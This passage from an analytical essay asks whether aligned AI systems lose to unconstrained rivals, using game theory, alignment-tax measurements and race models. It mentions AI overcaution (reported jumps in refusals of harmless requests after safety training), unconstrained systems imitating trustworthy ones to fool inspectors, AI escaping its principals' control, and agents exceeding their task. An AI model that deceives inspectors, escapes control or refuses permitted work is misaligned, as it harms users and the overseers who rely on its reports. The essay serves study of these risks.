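Carlsmith's remedy for locusts is of this kind, with people either forbidding anyone to create agents with such values or keeping those agents too weak to matter. He found this both necessary and frightening, because a government powerful enough to prevent every dangerous kind of competitor might also be tyrannical or end growth and discovery.

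The majority also has to do more to stop a minority than to match it. Each of Taylor's 99 teams can get its share by acting alone, but to stop the other 1%, they have to notice it in time and agree on what to do.

Policing hardly applies to the drone war, because the United States and China are roughly equal in strength and neither can enforce rules on the other. Christiano's 99-to-1 case is a good model of a few rogue systems in a world of mostly aligned ones. But when the two sides are nearly equal, Taylor's guarantee and policing are both weak, and a modest handicap from scruples could decide the result.

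### The advantage of being trusted

Scruples look like a pure disadvantage only if everyone else ignores them. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) gives the example of Jane, who wants to go to a party, but only if Brian stays away. If Brian's plans depend on whether his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane can treat them as fixed and choose what is best for her. But if Brian wants to go only when Jane does, each has to guess at a choice that depends on their own. Gauthier argued that people who always maximise their own aims do well in the first kind of situation, but in the second they fall further short of those aims than some less single-minded people do.

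Agreements are the main example. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents would both rather keep an agreement than both break it, but each does better by breaking it whatever the other does. If both always do what serves their goals best, both will break it and, knowing this, they may never make it. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, summarises Gauthier as reasoning that often agents can make such agreements only if they are disposed to keep them.

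Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement when she expects the other party to keep it too. Otherwise, she protects herself by refusing to cooperate.

*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) describes the easy case, in which everyone can see what kind of agent everyone else is. Constrained agents then cooperate only with each other, so straightforward agents never get any cooperation. A constrained agent therefore does better than a straightforward one if she has any chance of meeting another constrained agent, and no worse if she has none.

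Real agents can hide their dispositions, so Gauthier gave a second argument for the case where others can detect them only imperfectly. This argument uses the following quantities.

- The best payoff is 1, which an agent gets by exploiting a partner who cooperates. The exploited partner gets 0.
- Two agents who cooperate get u'' each, and two who don't get u' each. Both lie between 0 and 1, and u'' is larger than u'.
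- When two constrained agents meet, p is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate.
- When a constrained agent meets a straightforward one, q is the chance that she misjudges him and he exploits her.
- The share of constrained agents in the population is r.

Every agent starts from u', the payoff when nobody cooperates. A constrained agent meets another with probability r, and with probability p they cooperate, which gains her u'' − u'. She meets a straightforward agent with probability 1 − r, and with probability q she loses the u' that she would otherwise have had. Her expected payoff is

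u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward agent gains only when he meets a constrained agent and fools her. This takes him from u' to 1, so his expected payoff is

u' + rq(1 − u').

The constrained agent does better if the first expression is larger than the second. Subtracting u' from both and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

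The left side measures how much more often constrained agents succeed in cooperating with each other than are exploited by cheats. The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what honest partners gain by cooperating. The second term reflects the constrained agent's losses to cheats and grows as cheats become more common.

If u'' is 2/3, u' is 1/3 and half the population is constrained, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p/q must exceed 3 for constrained agents to do better. If constrained agents recognise each other 60% of the time (p) and straightforward agents fool them 20% of the time (q), both kinds expect a payoff of 0.4. If p rises to 80% and q falls to 10%, constrained agents expect 0.45 and straightforward agents about 0.37. But if p is 80% and q is 40%, straightforward agents do better.

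So being trustworthy helps an agent only if others can tell that it is, which is hard with AI systems. A developer can publish the rules that its system is supposed to follow, but a rival still has to find out whether the deployed system follows them. An unconstrained system would have good reason to imitate a constrained one, and would probably do it well if it were highly capable. The fine-tuned models that Dubiński and colleagues tested behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled their training data, which shows how an inspection could go wrong even if nobody intended to deceive the inspector.

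Inspectors could in principle examine an AI system's code and training records much more closely than anyone can examine a general's mind. In a war, though, inspection would require each side to show the enemy some of its most valuable secrets. The enemy would also need to trust the government that uses the system, because that government could replace an honest system with a dishonest one after the inspection.

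It isn't even obvious what the inspectors should look for. Mintoff points out that if each of us will cooperate only when we expect the other to, we may both wait forever. Defining constrained agents as those who cooperate with constrained agents is circular. To avoid the circle, he considers the philosopher Richmond Campbell's suggestion to look for agents that are ready to cooperate once the other party has done so. An inspector could at least test a system for that by letting it move second and seeing what it does.

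Another objection is that a rational agent might agree it was good to have this disposition and still cheat when the time came. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the argument is meant to rule this out by claiming that once an agent has acquired the disposition, it is rational to act on it towards similar agents. Critics of Gauthier have disputed that claim. The dispute may matter less for AI, since a developer who managed to train the disposition into a system would not have to persuade the system again each time it had a chance to cheat.

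The developer still has to choose which disposition to train, and will do so with its rivals in mind. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, but argues that the model may work only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chooses strategically, nobody can treat r as fixed, because each developer's decision changes the population that the others face.

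The condition becomes harder to meet as constrained agents become rarer. With the same payoffs as before, p/q must exceed about 2.1 when nine agents in ten are constrained, but 11 when only one in ten is. If the ratio stays at 6, constrained agents do better when they make up more than a fifth of the population and worse when they make up less. In Kokotajlo's economy of competing AI agents, trustworthy systems might therefore remain competitive while they are common, but once enough of them had lost out for other reasons, their honesty would become a disadvantage too.

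Gauthier's argument applies less well to the drone war. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with those who keep them, so it could help two governments make a ceasefire or a treaty on autonomous weapons. But a fleet that spares civilians whatever the enemy does follows a stricter rule, and Gauthier gives no reason to expect the enemy to reward it. Any reward would have to come from others, such as allies who would not fight beside a fleet that killed indiscriminately.

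## How does the paradox differ from the alignment tax?

Researchers usually use the term "alignment tax" for any extra expense, delay or loss of performance that comes from aligning a system. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to prefer an unaligned system. At the other extreme, aligning a system makes it useless, so people must either deploy an unaligned one or do without AI. Real systems presumably lie somewhere in between.

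Christiano described two ways of dealing with the tax. People can pay it, which may mean persuading one developer to accept it or helping several developers to accept it together, or researchers can reduce it, either by improving methods that are already easy to align or by finding ways to align the others. The paradox concerns the first option, since it holds that a side that pays the tax will lose to one that doesn't, and will therefore stop paying. If researchers reduced the tax to nothing, Cost would be false and the argument would not apply.

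The alignment tax is a gap between an aligned system and an unaligned one, and the paradox is the claim that this gap makes aligned systems lose to unaligned ones. Aligned systems might withstand a large tax or lose because of a small one.

### Kinds of tax

Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led OpenAI's safety team, separates three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the money, computing power and staff time spent on aligning it. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before the model is ready. These roughly match Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness, since they make a system worse, more expensive or later than its rivals.

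Leike suggested measuring a performance tax by how much more computing power the aligned model needs to get back to its rival's level. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one attempt on the rest, it uses 130% of the original computing power, so the tax is 30%. (His post gives 40%, apparently because it counts the first attempts as extra.)

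Expressing the tax as computing power makes it easy to see who can bear it. A state with twice its rival's computing power could bear a 30% tax and still have more than its rival. But the conversion works only where more computing power makes up for the loss. For example, a drone that is forbidden to fire on a hospital still won't do so if it has twice as much computing power.

His example of a development tax was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. He guessed that developing it had cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. The work also took time, about nine months for GPT-3, though by the time of the post OpenAI could do it in three by reusing its data and code. He warned that this saving would not last, because developers would need new methods for models whose work people struggle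 to check.

Carlsmith divides the tax differently. Part of it comes from the difficulty of training an AI system to have the values its makers intend. For example, it may be easier to train a system to pursue clicks than goodness, because clicks are easier to measure. The rest is the disadvantage that comes from the values themselves, which would remain even if teaching them to the system took no effort.

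Better alignment research reduces the work of making AI systems obey, but not the advantages they give up by following rules. It may even increase what they give up, because a fleet that follows its rules perfectly never breaks them by accident when doing so would have helped. In the drone war, for example, a drone passes up a shot because civilians are nearby. When China drops its rules, its drones can take those shots, but it still has to do most of the work of making them obey.

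### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurements come from language models and mostly show how much safety training damages a model's other abilities. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work in which various remedies also reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

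The losses can be much larger in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions. In one version, where every example contained the same kind of short thought followed by a refusal, the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The original model had scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason, so the safety training removed more than the reasoning training had added. The safety training also cut the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 60.4% to 0.8%.

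A second version used examples with long chains of reasoning from an existing dataset, SafeChain. The model lost only 7 points on the reasoning tests, but it still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions. The trade-off between capability and safety is not fixed. LIMO-32B, another reasoning model in the same study, lost 8 points on the science test after SafeChain training and became no safer.

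Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from training a model on text written in a style unlike its own. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the same model, restate the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on those versions. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original short refusals cut this to 18.5%, while training on the restated ones cut it only to 48.7%. The restated refusals led to safe responses 96.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the originals. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples could teach a model to refuse effectively, so some developers may be doing far more damage than necessary.

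Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, change the training algorithm instead. Training alters a model in many small steps. At each step, let g_s be the change that would most improve safety and g_r the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two broadly agree, the safety change does no harm to reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method replaces g_s with

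g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

This subtracts the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. The remainder is at right angles to g_r, so to a first approximation it does not affect reasoning. This approximation holds only for small steps, and the method allows for some damage that grows with the square of the step size.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. With five rival methods, it fell to between 60.0% and 63.5%. Scores rose slightly on a smaller and a larger model. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

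Sun and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the alignment tax, which seems a little overstated. They trained their model on mathematics and coding problems as well as safety examples, but compared it with a model that had none of this extra training. A determined rival would train on the mathematics and coding problems and skip the safety examples. Measuring the tax means comparing systems that are otherwise equal, so that rival's model is the right baseline.

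The 7-billion-parameter model also became more reluctant to help, a loss that a mathematics test can't detect. On three sets of harmless requests that look risky, it refused 4.7% before the safety training and 22.3% after. Safety training without special training against such mistakes raised the figure to 47.7%.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested for an alignment tax by comparing four models with copies altered to delete the internal pattern that produces refusals. An AI judge compared both versions' answers to harmless but sensitive-looking questions and either picked the more helpful one or called a tie. In English, it picked the copy's answer in 7.5% to 57.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Because ties were allowed, a figure below half doesn't mean that the aligned model won all the rest. For two of the models, the copy usually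 won more often in other languages than in English. Google's Gemma 3 lost to its copy about 19 percentage points more often in the other five languages than in English.

Refusals explained only part of this. Even when both versions answered, the judge often rated their answers differently on practicality and completeness. On ordinary test questions in English, however, all four aligned models scored 0.6 to 2.5 points higher than their copies. That is weak evidence that alignment helps, because deleting the refusals may have damaged the copies.

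This kind of tax can be close to zero on average and still be large wherever the limits apply. For example, EdgeRunner's military model answered hardly any of the veterans' questions until the company removed its refusals, yet a general test would have shown almost no tax. A government learns little from the average if the contest depends on the things the limits forbid.

The stage at which developers try to align a model may also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text about AI behaviour to the data a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add to their existing process. Developers can therefore reject a technique because it is hard to add, even if it does no harm to the finished model.

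### When the tax is negative

Alignment can also make a system more useful, in which case the tax is negative. After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, whether or not that helps the user. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and got examples of the task in its prompt. They preferred the smaller model because it had been trained to do what they asked. Leike thought most customers would prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI used much more computing power to run the original GPT-3.

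An uncontrolled system can also waste its principal's resources, as OpenAI's agents did in their attack on Hugging Face. A less capable model that stuck to the task would have served OpenAI better.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that systems do best when they aren't aligned with anything. But China's drones already follow orders, and the paradox compares them with drones that follow orders equally well and have no rules about civilians. The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 shows that making a system obey is beneficial, but not that limits on obedience have no drawbacks. Leike noted that the comparison left out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own.

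Whether the tax is positive or negative therefore depends on which unaligned system is used for comparison. The tax may well be negative relative to an uncontrolled system, at least for ordinary work. It is harder to see how alignment would be an advantage over an unconstrained system, apart from earning the trust of allies and other outsiders.

### From a gap to a defeat

OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, an image generator, with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike noted that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. But he thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market, since customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better supplier.

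In the same post, he was willing to accept a much larger tax on AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose the research needed for a new model would cost 1% as much as the model itself. A tax of 1,000% would raise this to 11% of the model's cost, which a developer could probably afford. The research system only has to finish its work on time and within budget, not outcompete other systems, so a tax that would bankrupt a seller of image generators might do it little harm.

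The two cases differ in decisiveness, or how strongly a small difference in capability changes the chance of winning. Economists have a simple formula for this. If an aligned system has capability x and its rival has capability y, the aligned system wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m),

where m is the decisiveness of the contest. If m is 0, the contest is a coin toss. If m is 1, it works like a raffle in which each side holds tickets in proportion to its capability. As m grows, the more capable side wins almost every time.

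| Aligned system's capability as a share of its rival's | Chance of winning, m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% | 47% | 38% |
| 90% | 47% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 84% | 46% | 15% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

A system with 90% of its rival's capability has a nearly even chance of winning when m is 1 and almost no chance when m is 50. Someone can therefore believe that the alignment tax is large and still reject the paradox, or believe that the tax is small and still worry that aligned systems will lose.

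The value of m in a drone war is hard to estimate. Weather, geography and luck reduce it, but luck tends to even out over the many battles of a war. If a side has a 47% chance of winning each battle and the battles are independent, it has only about a 30% chance of winning most of 101 battles. If each victory also makes the next one easier, as it did for the Americans in the story, a small early difference could matter even more.

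The formula also favours an aligned system that is more capable than its rival. With a 10% negative tax and m at 50, the aligned system wins more than 99% of the time. High decisiveness hurts whichever side is weaker, so it supports the paradox only if the tax is positive. An aligned system can also make up for a tax with other advantages. If alignment reduces its capability by 10%, it must start about 11% ahead to match its rival.

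The same formula also applies to delays. Suppose we measure capability by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, and that this length doubles every four months. A developer that is d months late then has 2^(−d/4) of its rival's capability. A one-month delay leaves it with 84%, or about 16% behind, which is the third row of the table. A six-month delay, the extra testing time that the Financial Express columnist imagined for OpenAI, leaves it with 35%, but it would still win about a quarter of the time if m were 1.

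A developer that needed three months to align a model, as OpenAI did, would fall 41% behind a rival that skipped the work. Few rivals would skip all of it, though, because customers don't want a model that only continues their text. The relevant delay is the time spent on safeguards that the rival can do without.

These percentages depend on the choice of units. If capability were measured as the square root of task length, a month's delay would leave the developer only about 8% behind. But the contest would be the same, so m would have to be twice as large to describe it. We can therefore infer little about the chance of winning from a tax of 8% or 16% unless someone has estimated m in the same units. The same is true of test scores. The drop from 65.5% to 64.8% that Sun and colleagues report looks like a handicap of about 1%, but nobody knows how much a point on those tests is worth in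 a market or a war.

### Small disadvantages over a long time

Kokotajlo worried about long contests because a gap that hardly matters in one round may decide the outcome over hundreds. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that natural selection could act on AI systems. The systems vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and companies and armies copy the ones that serve them best. If ruthless systems spread a little faster, they could become the norm without anyone choosing that outcome.

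Suppose that equal numbers of aligned and unaligned systems exist at the start. In each round of copying, the aligned ones multiply by x and the others by y. After n rounds, the aligned share of the population is

x^n / (x^n + y^n).

This is the contest formula with the number of rounds in place of m. An aligned system that spreads 1% more slowly falls from half the population to about 27% after 100 rounds, and to less than 1% after 500. Many rounds can therefore have the same effect as a highly decisive contest, and a tax too small to matter much in a war might be enough to remove aligned systems from an economy.

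This depends on the disadvantage recurring in every round. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued that the disadvantage could be almost nil even in the most extreme race. In an older version of the locust problem, he imagined a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and a rival, the locusts, that wants only to spread. Both send out probes that copy themselves at each star. The probes must carry vast amounts of technical information anyway, so an instruction to build happy lives at the end of the journey might add a billionth to the information they store and take a trillionth off their speed. After the locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the other probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than where the stars happened to lie.

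The locusts wouldn't have unlimited time to build on their lead either, because the universe is expanding and only a limited number of galaxies are within anyone's reach. Shulman accepted that burning resources for speed might help at first, but the happier civilisation could do the same while it helped, and stop when there was little left to claim. He thought the patience this takes would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Error-correcting codes could also keep the values of self-copying probes from drifting.

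Christiano has used this argument to answer people who fear that companies devoted to endless growth will squeeze out everything else. He thinks that human values could be preserved while giving up very little, even over cosmic stretches of time. One critic who debated him agreed about the long run but worried about the early years. In the critic's story, a company's board tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in, because the meetings slow the company down and its rivals have given them up. Every board wishes the others would stop dropping these meetings, but they fail to agree on a deal.

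Christiano replied that a chief executive is misaligned if it keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. He would fix the system, whereas the critic would put more effort into helping the companies bargain. If Christiano is right, the problem in the story is getting a system to pursue its principal's values, which better research could solve. But if the board can find out what it wants only through the check-ins, they will keep taking time however good the system is.

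Shulman's tiny estimate also applies only to values that can wait. His probes can put off building happy lives until the race is over, and a company can earn its money before spending it on leisure or art. A fleet can't postpone a rule against killing civilians until after the victory, because the rule applies during the fighting.

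## Does the outcome follow from the structure of the game?

The last three steps of the argument, Switch, Answer and Common loss, describe how two sides respond to each other. If these steps follow from the rules of the contest, the outcome will be much the same whatever the weapons are like. If they depend on how much an unconstrained system gains and how dangerous it is, the paradox may hold only in some contests.

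Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is negative-sum competition, in which every participant ends up worse off than they would have been under another available outcome. In an arms race, for example, two countries build large arsenals because each fears the other's, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Coordination would solve this problem, and though it may be hard to arrange, nobody wants it to fail. The second problem is that good values may be at a lasting disadvantage. Coordination may not help in that case, because somebody benefits from the disadvantage, as the locusts would.

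The drone war seems to involve both problems. Cost puts the side with scruples at a disadvantage, but Common loss means both sides would have done better if both had kept their scruples. If Common loss is true, the two governments share an interest in an agreement. In that respect, the paradox is less bleak than a story where the ruthless side wins and is happy with the result.

### A model with two sides

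A small model shows what each step needs. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

In a simple model, two equally matched sides each choose an aligned system or an unconstrained one. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one chooses an unconstrained system, it wins with probability 1/2 + d, where d depends on how large the alignment tax is and how decisive the contest is. Each unconstrained system also has a probability r of escaping its principal's control, independently of the other. If either system escapes, nobody wins and both sides lose L. There is little evidence on how large r is.

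The expected payoffs are as follows.

- If both sides stay aligned, each gets 1/2.
- A side that drops its limits alone gets (1 − r)(1/2 + d) − rL.
- Its aligned rival gets (1 − r)(1/2 − d) − rL.
- If both drop their limits, each gets (1 − r)²/2 − (1 − (1 − r)²)L.

Switching against an aligned rival pays if the second payoff is larger than 1/2. Rearranging gives

d > r(1/2 + L)/(1 − r).

If the rival has already switched, a side should switch too when the fourth payoff is larger than the third. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by 1 − r gives

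d > r(1/2 + L).

Suppose dropping the limits raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, so d is 0.2, and an unconstrained system has a 5% chance of escaping. The result then depends on L.

| What a side does | Payoff if L = 1 | Payoff if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Drops its limits alone | 0.615 | 0.465 |
| Stays aligned, as its rival does | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drops its limits, as its rival does | 0.354 | 0.061 |
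| Stays aligned alone | 0.235 | 0.085 |

When L is 1, each side loses as much from an escape as it gains from a victory. Each side does better by switching, whatever the other does, but if both switch, each gets 0.354 instead of the 0.5 it would get if neither did. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and all three steps hold.

When L is 4, each side does better by staying aligned, whatever the other does. A government in this position would keep its constraints even after its enemy had dropped theirs, because a second unconstrained fleet would add more danger than advantage. The rules of the contest are the same in both columns, so they can't be the cause of the paradox.

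Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt, in which each side's best reply is to match the other's choice of restraint or switching. Each side will then stay aligned if it trusts the other to do so. With these values of d and r, the game is a stag hunt only when L is between 3.3 and 3.5. The range is narrow because each system can escape independently, so a second unconstrained system adds nearly as much risk as the first.

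The threshold for Answer is always a little lower than for Switch. The side that answers already faces a chance r that its rival's system will cause a disaster, and in that case an escape by its own system does no further harm. So if two sides are equal and one gains by switching, the other gains by answering.

Common loss then follows too, because when both have switched, each is worse off by (2r − r²)(1/2 + L), which is positive whenever r is. This expression doesn't contain d because the two advantages cancel, leaving only the danger. If r is zero, so is the loss, and two governments with perfectly obedient fleets end up where they started, although the civilians under them may be worse off.

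When the sides are equal, Answer and Common loss follow from the structure of the game if Switch is true and unconstrained systems carry some risk. Whether Switch is true depends on d, r and L.

The model also assumes that neither side can react in time to what the other does, but in the drone war the Americans see what China has done and respond. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over the war and L is 1. China's payoff rate is then 0.615 until the Americans respond and 0.354 afterwards, compared with 0.5 if it had kept its rules. China gains from switching only if it is the only side without limits for more than about 56% of the war. A government that expects a quick response should therefore keep its rules even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided its rival would have done the same.

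### The side that is losing

China was behind when it dropped its rules. Let p be its chance of winning if both sides stay aligned, and suppose that switching alone raises this to p + d. If losing is still worth 0, switching is worthwhile when d exceeds r(p + L)/(1 − r). With p at 20%, L at 4 and r still at 5%, the threshold is 0.22, compared with 0.24 for an equal competitor. Being behind makes little difference as long as an escape is much worse than a defeat.

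A government that faces conquest may see no difference between the two. If losing also pays −L, every outcome except a safe victory is equally bad, so the government should simply maximise its chance of winning with its system under control. That chance is p if it stays aligned and (1 − r)(p + d) if it switches alone. Switching pays when

d > rp/(1 − r).

L has dropped out, so a worse disaster no longer deters anyone. With p at 20%, a gain of just over one percentage point is enough for a side to switch, and a side that is sure to lose will switch for any gain.

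Whether the Americans answer depends on how they value defeat. If they still value it at 0, they should answer only when d exceeds r(1 − p + L), which is 0.24 in this example. With d at 0.2, they should keep their rules, because they would still have a 60% chance of winning if China's fleet stayed under control, and dropping their limits would risk too much. Switch is then true but Answer is false. There is no common loss either, because China has raised its chance of a safe victory from 20% to 38% at America's expense.

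If the Americans also see defeat as a disaster, their threshold falls to r(1 − p), or 0.04, so they switch too. China's chance of a safe victory then falls from 20% to 18% and America's from 80% to 72%, so both are again worse off. But a government so desperate that it had no chance of a safe victory to begin with loses nothing when both switch, so the loss is not always shared.

Whether a losing side becomes reckless therefore depends mainly on what it expects to happen if it loses. A government that expects to survive a lost war has much more reason to worry about r than one that expects to be destroyed.

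### Races to build AI

In most published models, teams race to build a powerful AI system and are tempted to skimp on safety to finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s, which gives the winner a utility of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. To a team, a rival's success is as good as its own when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

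Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the two are equal, so

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

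The race to the bottom depends on the enmity between teams (e), the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (μ) and the number of teams (n), much as Switch depends on d, r and L, and for some values it doesn't happen. With two teams, μ at 1 and maximum enmity, the safety level s is a half and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to a half, both teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. With five teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because skill matters more than risk-taking.

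Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ at 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows either capability, a 33% risk when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when both teams know both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leading team that learns the runner-up is close behind.

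This may not be a reason for secrecy, because the teams learn only how strong their rivals are. They never see a rival cutting corners in time to respond, so they can't make their own restraint conditional on anyone else's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. Information about rivals may therefore be dangerous when teams choose only once, without seeing each other's choices, but useful when they can watch each other and adjust.

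*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) works out what each firm can expect in the same race before anyone knows who is most capable. The expected payoff is

E[safety] × (1/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)/n),

where E[safety] is the chance that the race ends without a disaster. The payoff is proportional to safety, so every firm loses from a more reckless race. With two firms, μ at 1, maximum enmity and full information, the chance of avoiding disaster is one in three, and each firm expects a third of what a perfectly safe race would have given it. This is Common loss in a very pure form. It holds on average, though a firm that already knows it is behind may see things differently.

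In these models a disaster harms everyone, but in *To regulate or not* (2019) it harms only the player who caused it. Players need many rounds of development to reach their goal. Precautions reduce a player's earnings and slow its progress, while skipping them risks a setback that wipes out what the player has earned. Two reckless players can still both end up worse off than two careful ones, because neither gains a lead and both still risk a setback. But a careful player loses nothing when a reckless rival fails, and may win by outlasting it. The model fits AI accidents that mostly harm the developer, such as a failed product, but not the escape of a superintelligence, which would harm others too.

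*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that a developer that ignores safety is caught and sells nothing in that round. Developers otherwise share the market in proportion to their speed, so one that ignores safety and is 50% faster than a careful rival gets 60% of it. With a one-in-five chance of exposure in each round, its expected share falls to 48%, less than the 50% it would get by taking precautions too. This calculation leaves out the cost of the precautions and any prize for finishing first. Customers who care about safety can therefore make d negative, but this effect is weaker in a war, where there are few such customers.

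### How many racers, and who slows down

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives is higher. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower this risk, depending on the size of the market. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, more resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both speed and safety.

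According to the same account, one firm can sometimes start a slowdown on its own. If it credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them may benefit. This is Answer working in the opposite direction. It can't happen in a two-choice prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to restraint is to defect, but a firm that chooses its speed from a continuous range may slow down a little when its rivals do.

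Gan is less hopeful about what a single firm can achieve by slowing down. His model follows three laboratories from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives them more time to learn how to make each new system safe. If they race, they reach that last stage in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the pace for all of them, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's, so racing leaves the laboratories themselves worse off as a group. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

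Gan also argues that laboratories race so fast because each wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the harm its speed might cause. At racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the total hazard by 0.083. Without the prize, a laboratory would go that fast only if a month were worth less than 0.0075, so the rest of the speed must come from the prize. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% when the assumed risk at full speed is 25%.

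Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a hypothetical scenario worked out by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose the speed he had assumed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be if the scenario is right, but it doesn't measure the contest's actual strength. If the journey takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the model fit.

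In the same model, the contest disappears if every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. None can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its research adds, so they slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. Real publication is slower and less complete, and Gan notes that it would also reach foreign rivals. Two armies at war are even less likely than laboratories to publish their discoveries.

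### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma but a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They give an example in which mutual restraint pays each state 10 and mutual racing pays 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed payoffs give the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint best in every case. Presumably they listed the other player first.)

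Part of their reason is the danger of losing control, but they add a danger that exists even if control never fails. A superintelligence that gives its owner a decisive military advantage would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that expected this might attack the data centres before the system was finished. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but they doubt that anyone could hide a project so large. If the rival's spies could get in, they might steal the system and erase the lead, and if they couldn't, the rival would have more reason to attack.

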